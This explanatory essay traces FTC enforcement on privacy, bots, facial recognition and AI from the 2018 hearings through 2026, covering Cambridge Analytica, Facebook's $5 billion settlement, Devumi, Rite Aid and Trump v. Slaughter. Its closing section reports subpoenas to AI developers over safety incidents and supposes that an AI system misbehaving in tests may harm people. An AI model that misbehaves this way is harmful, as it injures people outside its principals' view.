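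Simons wanted penalties because the FTC could prove that poor security was unlawful but found it very difficult to trace a particular person's loss to a particular breach. Without that link, it could not recover enough money to deter the next company. Pallone suggested that a fine in 2011, when the FTC first accused Facebook of misleading its users, might have prevented the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Vladeck also thought early fines would have deterred Facebook and Google. This is possible, but the FTC's settlement with Facebook had already exposed the company to penalties for a further violation, and Facebook still let Kogan's app collect friends' data.

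The Democratic commissioners made a broader case. Rohit Chopra wanted new privacy protections as well as better security. He argued that rules give companies clear notice, and that more people can take part in writing them than in a lawsuit. He recalled that established companies had wrongly predicted disaster before the 1998 children's privacy law. Slaughter wanted penalties, quicker rulemaking and power over telephone carriers, some of which she said knowingly passed on illegal robocalls.

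A rule can also relieve the FTC of proving injury each time. In a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee, a supporter of new privacy rules cited the FTC's telemarketing rule as a model. Because that rule lists the abusive practices, the agency need not show in every case that unwanted calls caused substantial injury. How soon the FTC could issue such a rule depends heavily on the procedure. Harvard's Belfer Center cites a US Chamber of Commerce estimate that the FTC's rules took less than a year on average under the ordinary procedure and five years under the Magnuson-Moss one.

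Robert Latta, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, objected that Congress had already given the FTC a power to write rules and that the agency had not used it in years. When Jan Schakowsky, a Democrat, asked why the FTC did not simply start writing rules, Simons said the work would take so much time and staff that he did not know whether the agency could finish. Noah Phillips, another Republican commissioner, supported data-security legislation but had not yet decided about rulemaking.

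*Ex-FTC Consumer Bureau chiefs, one from each party, agree on civil fines* (Baksh, 2018) reported in September that two former heads of the consumer bureau opposed greater rulemaking power and thought fines made more sense for security violations than for privacy ones. At the hearing five days earlier, Vladeck had wanted first-offence fines to be available in privacy cases as well, at least where other remedies were inadequate. He mentioned Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, where a data breach had ended marriages and no court order could repair the damage. Jessica Rich, another former director, later told Congress that the FTC needed more authority to be an effective privacy enforcer (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023).

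Beales gave the main argument against privacy fines. He said the meaning of "unfair" and "deceptive" was often unclear in privacy cases, so a company should first receive an order and pay only if it broke the order. (The FTC transcript attributes this answer to an official, but the moderator had put the question to Beales.) Beales's argument applies well to the alarm seller, which could hardly have known how the FTC would rule. It is weaker against a company that plainly lied about its data.

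He and Ohlhausen also preferred individual cases to general rules because nobody can foresee every good use of data. Banks and shops detect fraud partly with information that other companies collected for different purposes, and a rule that confined data to its original use could have prevented this. Ohlhausen accepted that case-by-case enforcement might be less predictable but thought the flexibility was worth it. In *Hearings on Competition & Consumer Protection in the 21st Century*, written for the think tank TechFreedom, Szóka, Owens and Dunstan (2018) argued that American internet companies had flourished because they did not need a regulator's permission to try something new. They warned the FTC against repeating the 1970s, when its broad use of its unfairness authority angered even a Congress controlled by the chairman's own party.

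Case-by-case enforcement works best when there are enough cases and courts decide some of them. Vladeck doubted that 20 or 30 lawsuits would deter thousands of app developers, many of whom did not know the law or did not care. Most FTC privacy cases end in settlements, which give other companies little authoritative guidance. Szóka and Owens themselves urged Congress in 2017 to encourage more litigation so that judges would develop the law.

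Rules also need enforcement. Vladeck said that Europe's older privacy rules were stricter than America's, but that companies had followed them only where regulators enforced them or there was a culture of compliance. A rule against targeting people by their inferred mental state would spare the FTC from having to prove how the alarm advertisement affected each buyer. But the agency would have to write it carefully, because it might also stop a mental-health charity from reaching anxious people who wanted its help.

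## What the FTC did about these technologies, 2019 to 2026

On 24 July 2019 the FTC announced a complaint against Cambridge Analytica and a $5 billion settlement with Facebook. Both cases were about what the companies had told people about their data, and neither challenged psychographic targeting itself.

### Cambridge Analytica and Facebook

Phillips noted in *Opinion of the Commission* that the FTC charged Cambridge Analytica with deception but not unfairness. One count concerned the false assurance in Kogan's app that it would not collect identifiable information. The other two concerned the company's claims about Privacy Shield, a programme under which American companies promised to protect data sent from the European Union. In November 2019, the commissioners voted 5–0 to uphold all three counts. They inferred that the assurance had changed people's decisions, since the company added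 it only after many had refused.

The first count covered only the people who used the app. Their millions of friends never saw the assurance, so it could not have misled them. A company that honestly asked for consent before scoring voters' personalities would not have been liable under this theory.

The FTC's *Final Order* went further than the charge by requiring Cambridge Analytica to destroy the data from the app and anything derived from it, "including any algorithms or equations". Without that clause, the company could have deleted the data and kept the personality model. Kogan and Nix accepted similar terms in settlements. But the company had filed for bankruptcy in May 2018, and the order imposed no fine.

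The FTC could fine Facebook because the company was already under a 2012 consent order. According to the FTC, Facebook broke that order by letting apps take data about users' friends, even when those friends had chosen more restrictive privacy settings. Four months after the order became final, Facebook removed a warning about this sharing from its main privacy page. The FTC alleged that the sharing continued until at least June 2018, four years after Facebook announced it was ending the practice.

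The $5 billion was about 9 percent of Facebook's revenue for 2018 and almost 20 times the largest previous privacy penalty anywhere. The settlement also required an independent privacy committee on Facebook's board and a privacy review of every new product. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had to certify every quarter that the company was complying with its privacy programme, and could face personal civil and criminal penalties for certifying falsely.

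The three Republican commissioners approved the settlement and the two Democrats opposed it. Chopra (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, objected that Facebook could still decide how much data to collect and what to do with it, "as long as it creates a paper trail". He blamed the violations on behavioural advertising, which uses people's past behaviour to predict which advertisements will influence them. He saw Cambridge Analytica's profiling as a small version of Facebook's own. He also complained that the majority cited no estimate of what Facebook had gained, although in 2012 the FTC had made Google pay more than five times its unjust gains.

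The maximum penalty was then $42,530 per violation, so $5 billion was the maximum for about 118,000 violations. More than 185 million people in the United States and Canada used Facebook every day. If each user counted as one violation, the maximum would be nearly $8 trillion, which no judge would award. The majority argued that a court was unlikely to give the FTC as much money, or as much control over how Facebook was run, even after years of litigation.

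The U.S. District Court (2020) in Washington approved the settlement the following April. The judge called Facebook's alleged conduct "stunning" and said it raised doubts about whether the laws on personal data were adequate, but considered those doubts largely a matter for Congress. McSweeny had raised the same doubts in 2018.

### Fake followers and the end of easy refunds

The FTC dealt with bots more directly. In October 2019 the FTC (2019) accused the company Devumi of selling fake followers, subscribers, views and likes on Twitter, YouTube, LinkedIn and other platforms. The buyers included actors, athletes, musicians, investment firms and recruiters.

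The people at risk of being misled were those the buyers wanted to impress, such as clients and employers. Devumi had made no claims to them, so the FTC argued that the company had supplied its customers with the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, which is itself deceptive under Section 5. This let the agency sue one supplier instead of thousands of buyers. Devumi's owner agreed to a $2.5 million judgment but had to pay only $250,000 of it, according to MediaPost's *FTC Sanctions CEO Of Company That Sold Fake Followers*.

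Politicians can buy the same followers as musicians. In *Twist It, Pull It, Bot It*, a post for the *Minnesota Law Review*, Silberberg noted that the FTC generally stays out of political matters and saw the Devumi case as the end of that neutrality. But the FTC pursued a commercial seller, while New York's attorney general pursued the companies behind the fake comments to the FCC.

At Congress's request, the FTC issued a report on social media bots in July 2020. It said that bots were cheap and effective, that the market for them was thriving in the open, and that platforms still had trouble detecting them. It concluded that Section 5 could apply, depending on the facts.

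The FTC sued Devumi's owner in federal court, where the agency could at the time recover money for a first violation. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this practice in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), a case involving Scott Tucker, a payday lender whom a lower court had ordered to pay $1.27 billion. The FTC had relied on Section 13(b) of its statute, which allows a court to grant a "permanent injunction". The justices held unanimously that an injunction stops future conduct and does not include repayment for past conduct. Section 19 of the statute did provide for repayment, but with conditions that the FTC's reading of Section 13(b) would have let it avoid.

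Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) sets out the route that remains for a first violation of Section 5:

1. The FTC brings an administrative case and obtains a final order telling the company to stop.
2. It then sues the company in federal court.
3. There it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

A payday lender that lied about its charges might well fail that last test. The alarm company in the earlier example would probably pass, because nobody has established that targeting anxious people is unlawful.

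The US Chamber of Commerce told Congress that any bill restoring the FTC's power to recover money should keep the requirement of dishonesty or fraud, so that companies would pay only for clear violations. Several witnesses at a congressional hearing wanted the FTC to have more flexibility to repay consumers. The House passed a bill to restore the power in 2021, but it did not become law.

### Rules and technologists, 2022 to 2024

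The ruling made rules more valuable to the FTC, because a company can still owe money the first time it breaks one. In August 2022, under Lina Khan, a Democrat, the agency took the first step towards a general rule on personal data. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022) asked the public how companies collect, analyse and sell data, and whether the agency should restrict them. Of the FTC's documents, it comes closest to McSweeny's concerns about psychographics and predictive analytics.

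Like Solove, the FTC doubted that consent protects people, and it added that people may have no real alternative to accepting a company's terms. It suggested that "individual consumer consent may be irrelevant" because the practices were so widespread. It also cited reports that advertising systems automatically find the people most vulnerable to fraud. One marketer had said that Facebook's system finds "the morons for me". Such a system can learn from who responds, so it doesn't need personality scores.

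The commissioners voted 3 to 2 to publish the notice. Phillips, one of the two Republicans who dissented, thought such a broad rule would turn the FTC into a legislature. The other, Christine Wilson, worried that it would disrupt work on a privacy bill then before Congress. That bill failed, and the FTC never proposed a rule, although its September 2025 agenda still listed one as a possibility. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which favours less regulation, noted that the agency's plan for 2026 to 2030 does not mention commercial surveillance, and concluded that the FTC appeared to have "quietly abandoned" the project.

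Two narrower rules did take effect in 2024. The first, in April, bans impersonating a business or government agency. The FTC also proposed extending it to impersonating individuals, citing AI-generated deepfakes. The second, in October, bans fake reviews, including those written by AI. It also bans selling or buying bot-generated followers for commercial purposes if the seller or buyer knew or should have known they were fake. A company like Devumi can now owe more than $50,000 per violation for a first offence.

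Each rule took about two years from first notice to final vote, although the FTC used the long Magnuson-Moss procedure. This supports Slaughter's view that the procedure's reputation was overblown, at least for practices that hardly anyone defends. Both final votes were unanimous. A rule on targeted advertising would have affected the way much of the internet makes money, and would have met far more opposition.

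McSweeny's proposal for more technologists fared better. In February 2023 the FTC created an Office of Technology, though she had wanted a full bureau. The office's staff help with investigations and advise the commissioners.

In December 2023 the FTC used its unfairness power against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, over a system that made predictions about people. It alleged that the company had used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to identify suspected shoplifters without taking reasonable steps to prevent false matches. Employees followed customers, searched them or accused them in front of others. One of those searched was an 11-year-old girl. False matches were more common in shops in mostly Black and Asian areas.

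Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years, and to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. The case shows that the FTC can act against a company over inaccurate predictions without finding that the company lied. The injuries were much easier to prove than those from a targeted advertisement, because an employee had stopped a particular person at a particular time. But Rite Aid settled, so no court decided whether the FTC's theory was right.

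### A narrower approach from 2025

The FTC changed course when Andrew Ferguson, a Republican, became chairman in January 2025. He quickly closed public comment on "surveillance pricing", the use of personal data to set prices for particular shoppers.

The FTC had begun studying surveillance pricing in July 2024, using its power to demand information from companies it has not accused of wrongdoing. Staff published their first findings three days before President Trump took office. Retailers "frequently use" information such as shoppers' location and browsing history, according to Retail Brew's *New FTC chair shuts down public comment on retailers’ surveillance pricing* (2025). In one hypothetical example, a shop that identified someone as a new parent could show them more expensive baby thermometers first.

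Ferguson had supported the study but opposed publishing findings before it was complete. Alvaro Bedoya, a Democratic commissioner, objected when Ferguson ended the comment period. "Rather than let the American people speak to him, Chairman Ferguson shut them out," he said (Bloomberg Law's *FTC Pulls Five Biden-Era Actions From Public Comment* (2025)). *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026) reports that Ferguson later told senators the agency was working on personalised pricing and might issue a policy statement.

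The FTC also reversed a 2024 case against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing assistant. It had accused Rytr, as it had Devumi, of giving customers the means to deceive. Users could type a few words and receive a product review with details they had not supplied. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented because the FTC had not shown that anyone had published a false review made with the tool. He thought the possibility of fraud alone did not make a general-purpose tool unlawful.

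In December 2025 the FTC set aside the Rytr order because it "unduly burdens" innovation in AI, as the Washington Legal Foundation recounts. Ferguson had a reasonable point about the difference between the two companies, since fake followers have almost no honest use, whereas someone can start a genuine review from an AI draft. But evidence of harm is hard to collect when fake reviews look real.

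The next month the head of the FTC's consumer bureau said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in its planned rules (Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids’ Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (2026)). The agency preferred to enforce established laws, especially the children's online privacy law, and Mondaq's *Privacy Law Recap 2025* describes a move away from new theories under Section 5. Supporters of this restraint think the FTC had exceeded its authority. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who once ran the agency's policy planning office, accused Khan of pursuing a "weaponized political agenda" and compared her tenure to the agency's overreach in the 1970s (transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing*).

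Although the FTC held back on rules, it did examine AI. In September 2025 it demanded information from seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies test for harm to children and how they make money from keeping users engaged. These chatbots give new form to McSweeny's concern about emotional manipulation, because users may tell a companion directly what advertisers once had to guess from their likes. Like the pricing study, the inquiry used the FTC's power to gather information, which cannot by itself stop a practice.

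Congress gave the FTC a stronger power over one kind of deepfake. Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025. Since May 2026, it has required online platforms to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including images made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not cover other deepfakes, such as one of a politician giving a speech. A platform can owe civil penalties for a first violation, and the law covers non-profits, which the FTC Act generally does not. Civil-liberties groups warned that platforms would delete lawful material to avoid penalties, because 48 hours leaves little time to check a complaint.

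### Presidential control and AI accuracy

When McSweeny left the FTC in 2018, she hoped that future commissioners would protect its independence. In March 2025 Trump dismissed its two remaining Democrats, Bedoya and Slaughter, without claiming that they had done anything wrong, and Slaughter sued over her dismissal. The law let a president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court had upheld that limit in 1935.

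On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overturned the 1935 decision. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officials who exercise the president's power must answer to the president, who answers to voters (Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*). Caruso (2026) welcomed the decision in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, arguing that FTC commissioners could make policy, bring cases and judge disputes with "no meaningful check on their power".

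Supporters of the FTC's independence argue that a president should not be able to protect friendly companies or punish hostile ones. The ruling did not cause the changes of 2025, which a new chairman could have made anyway. But a commissioner who disagrees with the White House about a company now risks dismissal.

Two days later the FTC released a proposed policy statement on AI, written on the president's instructions. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a December 2025 executive order had told the agency to address state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". The vote on the five-seat commission was 2 to 0, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026).

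The FTC proposed to treat an AI company as potentially deceptive if it secretly steered its system towards an ideological or other goal that users had not asked for. Ordinary errors, or "hallucinations", would not by themselves break the law, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). For example, an employer might ask a system to rank job applicants by expected performance when the developer has secretly adjusted the scores to favour one group. The employer would not receive what it asked for, and the omission could well affect its choice, so to that extent the case fits the usual test for deception.

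The FTC then argued that Section 5 overrides conflicting state laws. It cited Colorado's AI law, which it said could push companies to alter accurate results to avoid liability for discrimination. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) replied that the FTC wrongly assumed AI outputs were neutral and reliable to begin with. If a hiring system was trained on data from an employer that mostly promoted men, adjusting its scores may make them more accurate.

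EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, argued that the statement would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough. It also argued that the agency had no power to override state AI laws that Congress had left in place. The International Center for Law & Economics also found that the argument about state law fit poorly with the FTC Act. The proposed statement is the FTC's most direct use of Section 5 on AI, and it is aimed partly at states that tried to regulate AI.

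### The investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The investigation began that summer and concerns possible violations of consumer-protection law. The agency sought records on safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and the risks of AI systems that act autonomously, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* (2026).

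On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. People at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

The subpoenas do not accuse either company of breaking the law, and the FTC is again relying on its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. Deception would be the simpler charge if either company had told customers that its safeguards worked better than they did. Unfairness would be harder to prove. An AI system that misbehaves during a company's own tests may harm people who never bought anything from that company, like the strangers whom hackers attacked through other people's cameras in 2016. The FTC would still have to show that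 this harm was substantial.
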